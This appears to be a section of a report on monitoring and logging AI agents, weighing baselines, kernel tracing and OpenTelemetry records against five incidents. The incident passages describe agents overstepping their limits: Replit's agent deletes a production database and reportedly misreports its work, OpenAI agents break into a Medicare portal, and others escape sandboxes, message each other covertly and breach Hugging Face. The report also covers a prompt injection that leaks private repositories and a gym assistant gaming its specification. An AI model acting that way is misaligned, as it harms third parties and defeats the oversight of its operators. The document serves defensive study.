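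Published detectors for agents have false-alarm rates far above 0.01%. Even the best versions of TraceAegis and of Zavrak's detector flagged between 3% and 8% of normal traces. The tests were also too small to show a rate as low as 0.01%. If a detector raises no false alarm in *n* normal runs, an operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 normal traces, apparently the number in the TraceAegis test, that limit is 1%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

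Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful runs than real traffic does. If half of all runs were harmful, 99% of alerts would be correct for the same detector, which catches 95% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that an F1 score from a benchmark gives little information about performance in deployment.

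The five harmful runs a day are an assumption that an operator can't easily check. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a random audit of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding none. With 50 harmful runs a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 9% of alerts would be true, so the conclusion would be similar but less severe.

### Separate baselines for each task and version

Defenders of baselines reply that much of the variation comes from mixing different kinds of work, so each kind should have its own baseline. Yagubyan's results support this for clearly defined tasks. Separate baselines help a general assistant less, because its requests must first be sorted by type, and vague requests are the hardest to sort and also produce the most varied runs.

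Each baseline also needs its own check of the false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that an acceptable overall rate does not guarantee an acceptable rate in every group. If 95% of the help-desk agent's runs are password resets with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the rest are refunds with a rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is an acceptable 1%, but about one refund in ten triggers a false alert.

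Model updates add to the work of maintaining a baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a monitor that compares a model's written reasoning with an approved path. When the provider releases a new version of the model, the operator must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, and build and validate a new baseline before reinstating the agent. This prevents misleading comparisons, but the agent is out of service in the meantime.

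How long that takes depends on how busy the agent is. An assistant with 20 runs a day, spread evenly over five types of task, would need 150 days to collect 600 runs of each type, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-200 action. If its model changed every three months, it would never finish. The help-desk agent completes 600 runs in less than half an hour, though its rarer tasks would take longer. An operator could also replay recorded requests on the new version in a sandbox to have a baseline ready before the switch, but those requests may not include new kinds of work.

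### Effects and destinations instead of exact order

Another reply is that a baseline doesn't have to record every step. It can record effects, meaning which data the agent read or changed, what left the system and where it went. In the pair of coding runs that diverged after 93 tokens, one agent searched a file and the other a directory, but both only read code at that point, so a baseline of effects would treat the two searches alike. The figures for Claude Opus support this approach, since the share of actions that read files changed much less than the commands used to read them.

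Destinations are especially useful in a baseline for a narrow agent. The help-desk agent may word its emails in thousands of ways, but nearly all of them go to the customer on the ticket. Linking each email to the lookups before it would also partly answer the sceptics' point about sequences.

A general assistant has a less regular set of destinations. In a single week, a coding assistant may have good reasons to download a package from a new site, open an unfamiliar repository and contact a new service. A baseline that describes effects ignores differences in method, but new work still looks unfamiliar. The Cloud Security Alliance's point about broad legitimate access therefore remains strong for this kind of agent.

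Coarse descriptions also lose information. If the baseline records only "emailed a colleague", a routine question looks the same as an email containing the whole customer database. The operator could also record the amount and type of data sent, but each extra detail brings back some of the variation that the coarse description removed.

### Combined signals and ranked cases

Combining signals could in principle reduce false alarms enough. Suppose one detector monitors destinations and another monitors the volume of data, and each catches 95% of harmful runs and flags 1% of normal ones. If their errors are independent and the operator reacts only when both flag a run, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, while detection falls only to about 90%. That leaves about five false alerts and 4.5 true ones a day.

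However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, at the end of a quarter, an agent may send unusually large reports to people it rarely writes to. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the normal runs that the first one flags, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.2%, or 100 false alerts a day. Signals from different sources should overlap less than scores from the same trace. An operator could, for instance, give priority to an unusual run if a tool server had also changed that morning.

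The strongest reply is that operators can use a deviation score to choose which runs staff review, rather than relying on it alone to decide which are harmful. If staff can review 50 runs a day, the operator can send them the 50 with the highest scores. If half of the harmful runs were among those 50, staff would see two or three every day, although about 95% of the runs they read would still be harmless. Fifty runs picked at random would include a harmful one about once in 200 days, so staff would find about 500 times as many harmful runs by using the ranking.

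This works only if the detector can separate the most suspicious runs from the merely unusual ones, which some detectors can't do. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system for a related problem, warning when an agent's run is likely to fail. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, it caught 84% of failures in one setting on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of varied command-line tasks, it never caught more than 31%. In 25 of 48 trials it raised no alerts, because so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that any threshold low enough to flag a run would have caused too many false alarms. If the help-desk detector gave its highest score to 1,000 runs a day, staff would have to choose their 50 from these at random.

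Reviewers may also lose concentration when nearly everything they read is harmless. Staff may lose trust more slowly in a daily list they know to be mostly harmless than in an alarm meant to signal an attack, but that would need testing.

Even if all these replies succeed, the software can learn harmful behaviour as normal if it occurs during the learning period, and a baseline will miss harmful behaviour that looks like the agent's ordinary work.

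### A test that could settle the dispute

The studies of regularity described here used benchmark tasks, and most of the detector tests contained far too many attacks. A better test would use production traces from at least two agents, one narrow and one general:

1. The operator records several months of ordinary runs, including at least one model update, and builds the baseline from the early part.
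2. Before seeing any results, the operator fixes the number of runs that staff can review each day. This sets the threshold.
3. Testers create at least 100 harmful runs in a copy of the system, using only calls that the agent's permissions allow. Some of the testers know the baseline and try to imitate normal work.
4. The operator mixes these runs into later traffic and counts how many fall within the daily review limit, separately for each type of task and for the periods before and after the update.
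5. The operator compares the result with that of a few fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone except the customer on the ticket.

The later traffic should contain at least 30,000 normal runs to show a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. Someone also has to read the highest-scoring runs that the testers did not create, because a few of them may be real attacks. With 100 harmful runs, the estimated detection rate would have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

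If the baseline caught most of the harmful runs within the review limit, both before and soon after the update, the sceptics would be wrong about that type of agent. If it caught no more than the fixed rules did, the operator would do better to write rules instead. Existing evidence suggests that a narrow, busy agent has a reasonable chance of passing this test, and that a general assistant with broad access has a much smaller chance.

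## What must be recorded to judge an agent's actions

A test on production traces is limited by what the traces record. If they show that an agent read a customer table but not what task it was working on, nobody can tell whether the read was part of an attack. The other three views depend on the same evidence. An operator who limits authority in advance needs to know whether a blocked call was legitimate before widening a rule. One who reduces permissions to those the agent has been observed using needs to know whether that use was justified, and one who tracks components needs to know which versions a particular run loaded.

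### Three records of one database query

Suppose the help-desk agent sends this query to the company's database, which returns 4,812 rows:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE plan = 'premium'
```

Ben Naim's three linked records would each contain something different:

| Record | Contents | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access event in the database's log | At 14:02:07, the account `helpdesk` read 4,812 rows of `customers` | Which data left the database, when, and under which credential | Who or what used the account, and for which task |
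| Tool call in the harness's log | Run 7731, step 6: the tool `run_query`, the query and its result | Which run asked for the data, and in what words | Why it asked, and whether the tool did anything else |
| Context before the call | The user's request, the ticket and earlier results | Whether the query fits the request, and whether any other text called for it | Whether the query ran, and which text influenced the model |

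A support manager might have asked the agent to warn premium customers about an outage, which would make the query part of its job. Or the agent might have been handling a password reset when it followed a hidden instruction in the ticket to list the premium customers. The access event and the tool call would be identical in both cases, so a reviewer could tell them apart only from the context.

Even the full context doesn't prove what caused the call. If the model read both a vague request and a hidden instruction, it may have acted on either, and its written reasoning may not give the real cause. An investigator can repeat the step several times in a sandbox without the hidden instruction and check whether the agent still makes the call.

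Someone also has to match the three records to each other. The most reliable way is for the harness to give each run an identifier and attach it to every call. For a database query, the identifier can go in a comment, which appears in the database's log if the log keeps the full text of queries. Half of survey respondents could not audit every action of their agents, and an organisation without these links can be in the same position even if it has all three records.

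### Logs from the harness or a gateway

The harness is the easiest place to record a run, because the request, the model's answers and the tool calls all pass through it. An operator can also put a gateway between the agent and its model or tools. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, explains that a gateway can record the model, delay and token count of every request it forwards. The gateway does not record planning and tool calls that stay inside the application, or any request that takes another route.

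These logs are informative because they contain tool names, arguments and often the conversation. TraceAegis found unusual sequences using only a gateway's log of calls. But a survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging systems record inputs, outputs and timing more consistently than the agent's reasoning or the permissions that applied. An investigator may therefore know exactly what an agent did but not whether anyone had authorised it.

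The main weakness of a log kept by the agent's harness is incomplete coverage. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that a single shell command can have effects the log misses. The harness might record that the agent ran `build.sh`, but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to edit a log on the same machine, so the operator should send the records somewhere the agent cannot write.

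### Records from the kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every program's system calls, so a record made there also covers scripts that bypass the harness. On Linux, an administrator can make such a record with eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel loads each program only after verifying that it will finish and use memory safely.

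Kernel events mean little by themselves. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a data analysis script and a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one. In a list of kernel events, both appear as a process writing to a file.

The events also cover only one machine. For the premium customers' query, the kernel on the agent's machine would record a connection to the database server but not the table or the number of rows. The operator would still need the database's log. A company that uses an agent as an online service can't collect kernel records, because the agent runs on the provider's machines.

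### AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to connect kernel events with the model's instructions, without any change to the agent's code. It works in four steps:

1. An eBPF program attaches to the library that encrypts the agent's network traffic. It copies prompts before encryption and answers after decryption.
2. A second eBPF program records when processes start, open files and connect to the network. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes it started, directly or indirectly.
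3. AgentSight links each event to a model answer using three clues. The event should come from the agent's family of processes, it should follow the answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and its details should match the answer, for example by containing the same filename or web address.
4. Another language model reads the linked trace, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

In the main case study, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions pointed to a web page where a hidden prompt told the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which ran from the page download to the outgoing connection. The second model concluded that these actions did not fit the agent's task.

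AgentSight also found problems that were not malicious. One research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In a team of six coding agents, some had to wait because others had locked the files they needed. All three cases are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Hostile text in the trace could also mislead the second model, as it could any language model used as a judge.

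Recording adds little time. With AgentSight running, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a program, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured between 1.7% and 4.5% on similar tasks. Chance may explain part of these figures. The 4.9% comes from three runs with AgentSight and three without, and amounts to 1.1 seconds. One slow answer from the model could add that much. Zheng and colleagues do not report what the second model's analysis costs.

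### Tracking effects through files

AgentSight's clues fail when an action's effect comes late. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which a hijacked agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker. The scheduler is outside the agent's family of processes, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

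Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, solve this by marking processes and files in the kernel. The agent starts with a mark, which spreads by four rules:

- A process that a marked process starts receives the mark.
- A file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps the mark if someone renames it.
- A process receives the mark when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it receives the mark too.

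In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring program on the same machine then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records traces inside an application, captured the agent's part of this chain but not the monitoring program's. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result shows that the software is repeatable but doesn't show whether it would follow an unfamiliar attack.

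Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a workload with many short-lived processes and file operations. It does not examine prompts, so an investigator can learn that the agent caused an effect but not which request led to it. It does not yet follow data through network connections. Its marks also disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards cached information about a file to free memory, so a script that an attacker schedules for next month might not be traced to the agent.

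The rules can also mark too much. If a marked process adds one line to a log that a backup program reads every night, the backup program is marked too, and so is every file it writes afterwards. Within days, most of the files and processes on the machine could appear to be the agent's work.

Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe combines the two approaches. It labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on through processes, files and network connections. To limit the spread, each independent prompt starts a new label, with a pointer to the old one if there was a connection. In one case study, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a project's AGENTS.md file, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced the later session's command back to the session that wrote the file, and it also traced the scheduled script. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have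 not yet measured how often its labels are wrong or missing.

### OpenTelemetry's common format

Each harness, gateway and monitoring tool could use its own format, which would make the records hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common format. Its traces consist of *spans*, each of which describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, its end and a link to the operation that caused it. The project's conventions for generative AI define the field names.

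OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for an agent's run, including the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The version cited here predates the conventions' move to their own repository. A request may name `gpt-4` while the answer comes from `gpt-4-0613`, so recording both would reveal a switch between versions.

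In this version, these spans have no field for the user behind a request or the permissions that applied, so an operator has to add both. Prompts and answers are optional because they are likely to contain personal data. The project also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large. With the default settings, an investigator can reconstruct the outline of a run but lacks the text that would explain it.

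The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider and the first conventions for MCP. Boyu Wang reports that the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" on 21 August 2026 and had no official release. If a baseline relies on a field that is later renamed, a change in the log format may be mistaken for a change in the agent.

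Developers also have to add recording to each agent framework, which takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has tried giving much of this work to a team of agents while engineers review the plan and the code.

### The agent, its user or another agent

If a developer and the coding assistant share an access token, GitHub logs the actions of both under the developer's name. An investigator can compare that log with the harness's record of tool calls. An event that matches a tool call probably came from the assistant. An event without a match may have come from the developer, but the assistant could also have read the token and contacted GitHub through a shell command. Kernel records from the developer's machine can settle which of them it was, because they show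 whether the assistant started the program that made the connection.

Matching requests to the assistant by time alone causes errors. Suppose the developer sends 60 requests an hour at random moments, and the assistant makes 200 calls a day during the same hours. If the investigator attributes to the assistant any request made in the second after one of its calls, they will misattribute about three of the developer's requests each day. Attaching a run identifier to each of the assistant's requests would avoid these mistakes.

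Giving the agent its own identity is better still, but when several people use the same agent, the log must also show whose request it was handling, as AWS recommends for tool calls. To decide who is responsible for an action, an investigator needs the context, because the user may have asked for the action, the model may have chosen it unprompted, or text written by a stranger may have caused it.

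Handing a task to another agent lengthens the chain of actions to record. In a sample trace from Sentry's *AI Agent Observability*, a research agent searches documents and passes the work to a writing agent by calling a tool named `transfer_to_writer`. The writing agent's model and tool calls appear under that call, so a reader can follow the task from one agent to the other. This works only if the software on both sides passes on the trace's identifier. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions include a standard way to pass it between an agent and a tool server.

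Wang, Sun and colleagues found that many logging systems record what each agent did but not how the agents were connected. If a research agent assigns a task to a writing agent, which then reads a customer table, the database log records only the writing agent's account. The operator also needs the user's original request and a record of what the research agent was allowed to delegate. Otherwise, an injected instruction that the research agent passed on would look like an ordinary assignment. One system in the survey sends delegated calls through a shared gateway, which links each action to the delegation and authorization behind it.

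### Storage and private data

The amount of storage depends on how the operator records the context. Suppose each of the help-desk agent's 50,000 daily runs has ten model calls, and each call adds 4 kilobytes of text. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model every time, so a log that stores each input in full needs

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 kilobytes per run

or 11 gigabytes a day. A log that stores only the new text needs 40 kilobytes per run, or 2 gigabytes a day. Tool definitions rarely change between runs, so the operator can keep one copy of each version and store its hash in the trace.

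Monitoring teams often save space by keeping a random sample of traces, which works well for measuring average delays but often misses rare attacks. If 5 of 50,000 runs are harmful, a 1% sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. It is safer to keep the access events and tool calls of every run and store less of the text.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. When the agent reads 4,812 customers' names and addresses, a log that includes results contains a second copy of them. Anyone with access to the log can then read this data, even without permission to read it in the database. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy model traffic before encryption, so their records may also contain passwords or keys that appeared in a prompt.

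Leaving out the text of prompts and answers would remove much of the evidence. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the rows, but usually have to read the prompt and the answer to understand a model's bad response. Boyu Wang advises that, before switching on content recording, operators decide where it is allowed, what the software filters out, where the records are stored, how long they are kept and who can read them.

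Filtering can preserve some of the evidence. The software could replace each customer's address with a code, so an investigator can still tell whether an email went to the customer on the ticket. It should not shorten the ticket, because the hidden instruction may be in the part it removes.

Deleting prompts and results after a fixed time protects customers but limits how far back an investigator can look. In the attack that Chu describes, an agent saves hostile text to its memory and acts on it weeks later. If the operator deletes prompts and results after 30 days and the agent acts 40 days after saving the text, the investigator will find the instruction in the agent's memory but not the document it came from. The source and date of each memory entry take little space and usually reveal less about customers than the conversation does, so the operator could keep them for longer.

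## Which controls would have helped in known incidents

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of the four views. They differ in who ran the agent, what its task was and how much harm it did. The most important facts are what the agent had permission to do, what it did, and who noticed and when. Whether another control would have helped is a matter of judgement, because nobody has rerun these incidents with that control in place. Operators need to know whether a control would have prevented the harm or only revealed it sooner.

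### Private repositories and public issues

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, shows how a stranger's bug report could make an AI agent publish private data. In the demonstration, a user has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to their GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The account holds a public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for the agent, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. It followed the instructions, read the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

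The researchers staged the attack on demonstration repositories, so there was no victim and nobody had to detect the leak. However, Microsoft (2026) found real prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors.

Noma Labs, the research arm of another security company, demonstrated a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows in 2026. This feature lets a team describe a routine job in ordinary language and have an agent do it automatically. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker only had to post one issue in a public repository to make the agent read a private repository and post its contents in a public comment.

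In both cases, the agent used only permissions that its owner had granted. A credential limited to the public repository would therefore have prevented the leak, whatever text the issue contained. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) supports this judgement by calling the workflow in Noma's test misconfigured. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma's researchers say that no change to the code can fix the flaw. They can both be right, because an administrator can deny the agent access to the private repository even though GitHub can't make a model immune to hostile text.

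A developer who works on public and private code needs access to both, so Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. The developer can still work on private code, but not in a session where the agent has read a stranger's issue in another repository. By default, Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

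Limiting permissions to those an agent had already used would probably have protected a workflow that had only ever answered issues in one public repository, provided the logs recorded which repositories it accessed. It would have protected the developer's assistant less, because the assistant might well have used the private repositories in the previous month and so kept its access to them.

A component list would have shown nothing unusual, because the tools were trustworthy and unchanged and the problem was in something the agent read while working, not in one of its components. A graph like AgentFlow's might have shown in advance that text from strangers could influence what the agent did with private code.

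A baseline that recorded which repositories are private could have flagged that the agent read from one and then posted publicly. It would have prevented the leak only if the harness had held the post until someone approved it.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent during a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes, but the agent deleted the production database. Lemkin noticed the deletion and complained publicly. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

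The Stack calls the incident a storm in a teacup, because backups existed and Lemkin had believed the agent when it said they would not help. That is a fair point about the damage, but an agent that deletes a database against instructions would still be dangerous on a system without backups. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up faults with fake data and reports, according to NDTV. If so, an operator would have learned little from the agent's own account of its work.

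The agent broke an instruction but stayed within its effective authority, since nothing outside the model stopped the deletion. Separate databases for development and production, with no credential for the production one, would have prevented it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began to separate the databases automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Of the five incidents, this one best supports setting limits in advance, because nobody had to predict the agent's tasks to know that an agent developing an application should not delete live data.

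The other controls look weaker. Twelve days of logs are a short record, and an agent that builds an application may have good reason to delete test data. If the logs did not distinguish the test database from the production database, a policy based on them could have left the agent with permission to delete production data. A behavioural baseline would have had the same short history, and an alert after the deletion would have added little because Lemkin soon found out anyway. A bill of materials that linked each tool to its data could have shown that the agent had access to the production database, but someone would still have had to read it and remove that access.

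### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicines as part of a test of its abilities. The agent could use the web but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

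Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

Nobody noticed the breach for over seven weeks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

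The agent opened the portal's internal files without permission from either OpenAI or Services Australia, so an administrator who reviewed its formal permissions would have found nothing to remove. Its effective authority exceeded those permissions because the portal had a flaw that the agent could exploit. Limiting its permissions to those it had been observed using would have failed for the same reason.

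A list of approved websites might not have helped either, since a government statistics portal is an obvious site to include for research on public spending. OpenAI could have given the agent stored copies of public pages instead of a direct connection to websites. That would probably have prevented the breach, but the agent could not have retrieved any statistics that the portal produces only on request.

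An inventory kept by Services Australia might have revealed the flaw in the portal, but a list of the agent's components would not have, because the agent's operator did not run the portal. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* reports that 59% of Australian government entities said in 2025 that old technology hampered key security controls. The article argues against blaming old systems alone, because the organisations that run agents have duties too.

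A baseline of effects would probably have revealed the breach within hours if software had scored each run as it finished. Research agents read pages and rarely have a reason to create a file on another organisation's server. OpenAI has since introduced similar monitoring, which raises an alarm if a model uses the internet unexpectedly during tests, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The company credits this monitoring with helping it tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

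This is weak evidence for learned baselines. The alarm may follow fixed rules, and the prime minister had just criticised the company for a late warning, so it had good reason to send the next one quickly. The comparison also mixes detection time with disclosure time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 53 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, and better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay.

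### The gym-booking assistant

An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, commented on it the next day. In its notice, the agency did not say who discovered what the assistant had done, or when.

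The agency calls the problem specification gaming, which means achieving an objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. It repeats the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. That advice would probably not have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class seems low-risk. The agency also recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, which might have helped if the approval request had stated the effect on the other customer.

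The user could hardly have granted fewer permissions, because an assistant that books classes needs access to its user's account. But a customer's account should not be able to alter other people's places. The assistant went beyond what the gym meant to allow, whether or not the gym's software technically permitted the changes. The most reliable remedy was therefore for the gym's booking system to refuse any reservation outside the permitted period and any change to another customer's place.

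Logs of past use would not have helped to narrow the account's permissions, because the assistant needed the account for ordinary bookings. One person makes too few bookings to provide a useful baseline. The assistant's maker could build one from many users' records, but a fixed rule against changing other people's bookings would be simpler. Nothing suggests that a changed component played a part.

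### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure their full abilities.

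Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It could install software from an internal package service, using a credential that many agents shared. The agents used the service to leave messages for each other, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

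OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Its technical report and blog post give these dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided that the evaluation could continue.
- **5 July:** An alert followed the failure of the package service. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.
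- **19 July:** An alert about unusual use of credentials led to a wider investigation. The next day OpenAI linked the activity to the breach, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

The agents exceeded their permissions, but OpenAI's first repairs show that reducing permissions alone can do little to help. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weak points and restricted the requests that agents could send to the package service. On 8 July, a day after evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet again through another, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to the package service because some work required new software. A sandbox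 with a fixed set of packages and no link to any machine with internet access would probably have prevented the breach, but it would not suit every task.

Limiting the agents' permissions to those they were observed using would have been useless or harmful. The agents used the package service heavily, and by the end of June the logs would have shown them regularly using administrator access.

A component list might have revealed the break-in earlier, though it could not have warned of flaws that were in no catalogue. From 26 June, the agents added a user account and plug-ins to the package service, one of the components they depended on. Staff found these changes on 5 July, but a daily comparison with the approved configuration could have exposed them within a day.

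A baseline learned in June could have treated the agents' messages as normal, since they had been leaving them since May. The agents were also supposed to attack software, so a network scan from them was less surprising than one from a help-desk agent. A baseline of network destinations would have avoided that problem, because no ExploitGym task called for a connection to Hugging Face.

Even so, the main failure was in the response rather than in detection. Monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but staff let the evaluation continue. A rule that any unexplained contact between sandboxes stops the run would have ended the evaluation at that point. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but this is also a counterfactual judgement, and the company has an interest in the answer.

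The tasks were part of the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty might have given them less reason to look for answers elsewhere, but none of the four views covers this remedy.

### The incidents compared

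Each entry in the table is a judgement about what would have happened if the control had been in place. "Prevent" means the control would probably have stopped the harm, and "reveal" means it would probably have brought the harm to someone's attention sooner.

| Incident | Limits set in advance | Cuts to observed use | Component list | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2025 and 2026 (demonstrations) | Prevent | Prevent for a single-purpose workflow, doubtful for a general assistant | No effect | Reveal, or prevent if the harness held the public post |
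| Replit, July 2025 | Prevent | Doubtful | Could show the link to live data | Doubtful, with so little history |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Prevent only without direct web access | No effect | No effect | Reveal |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | Prevent only through approval or the gym's own checks | No effect | No effect | Doubtful |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Prevent only with complete isolation | No effect | Reveal changes to the package service | Reveal, but staff already had alerts |

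Narrower permissions would have been enough in the GitHub and Replit incidents, where the agents used access that someone had given them. In the other three cases, the agent did something that no administrator had listed as a permission. Limits set in advance could still have worked there, but only if they restricted what the agent could reach or if the systems it acted on ran their own checks. An operator who considered only formal permissions would have judged the Medicare agent harmless to Services Australia.

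### What the sample leaves out

These five incidents were chosen to be different, so the number of times a control succeeds in the table doesn't show how often it would succeed in general. Component tracking does badly partly because none of the five began with a hostile component. It would have done better if the table had included the compromised email package postmark-mcp. Two of the five also involve research agents at one company, which ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get.

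Incident reports also omit the cases where preventive controls worked. If narrow credentials stop 95 of 100 attempted leaks, only the other five become incidents, and someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that the control never works. Successful early detection can also go unreported. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, the public might never have heard of it.

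Other incidents go unnoticed, because a copied file doesn't attract attention the way a deleted database does. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only by searching old records. It has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Few operators could afford such a search, and it is only possible for those that keep traces.

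A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This result is reassuring to the extent that the records show what the agents did on other systems.

Some incidents are known to the operator but not to the public. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that had been posting messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers revealed this, and OpenAI had apparently not disclosed it. The researchers think OpenAI employees probably knew, because the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that the researchers linked to the company.

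Independent reviews can also leave gaps. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. The missed warnings of May and June fall outside that period, so what is known about them comes largely from OpenAI itself.

Compulsory reporting would correct part of this bias. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings. A reporting law could reveal incidents that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but not breaches they never noticed.
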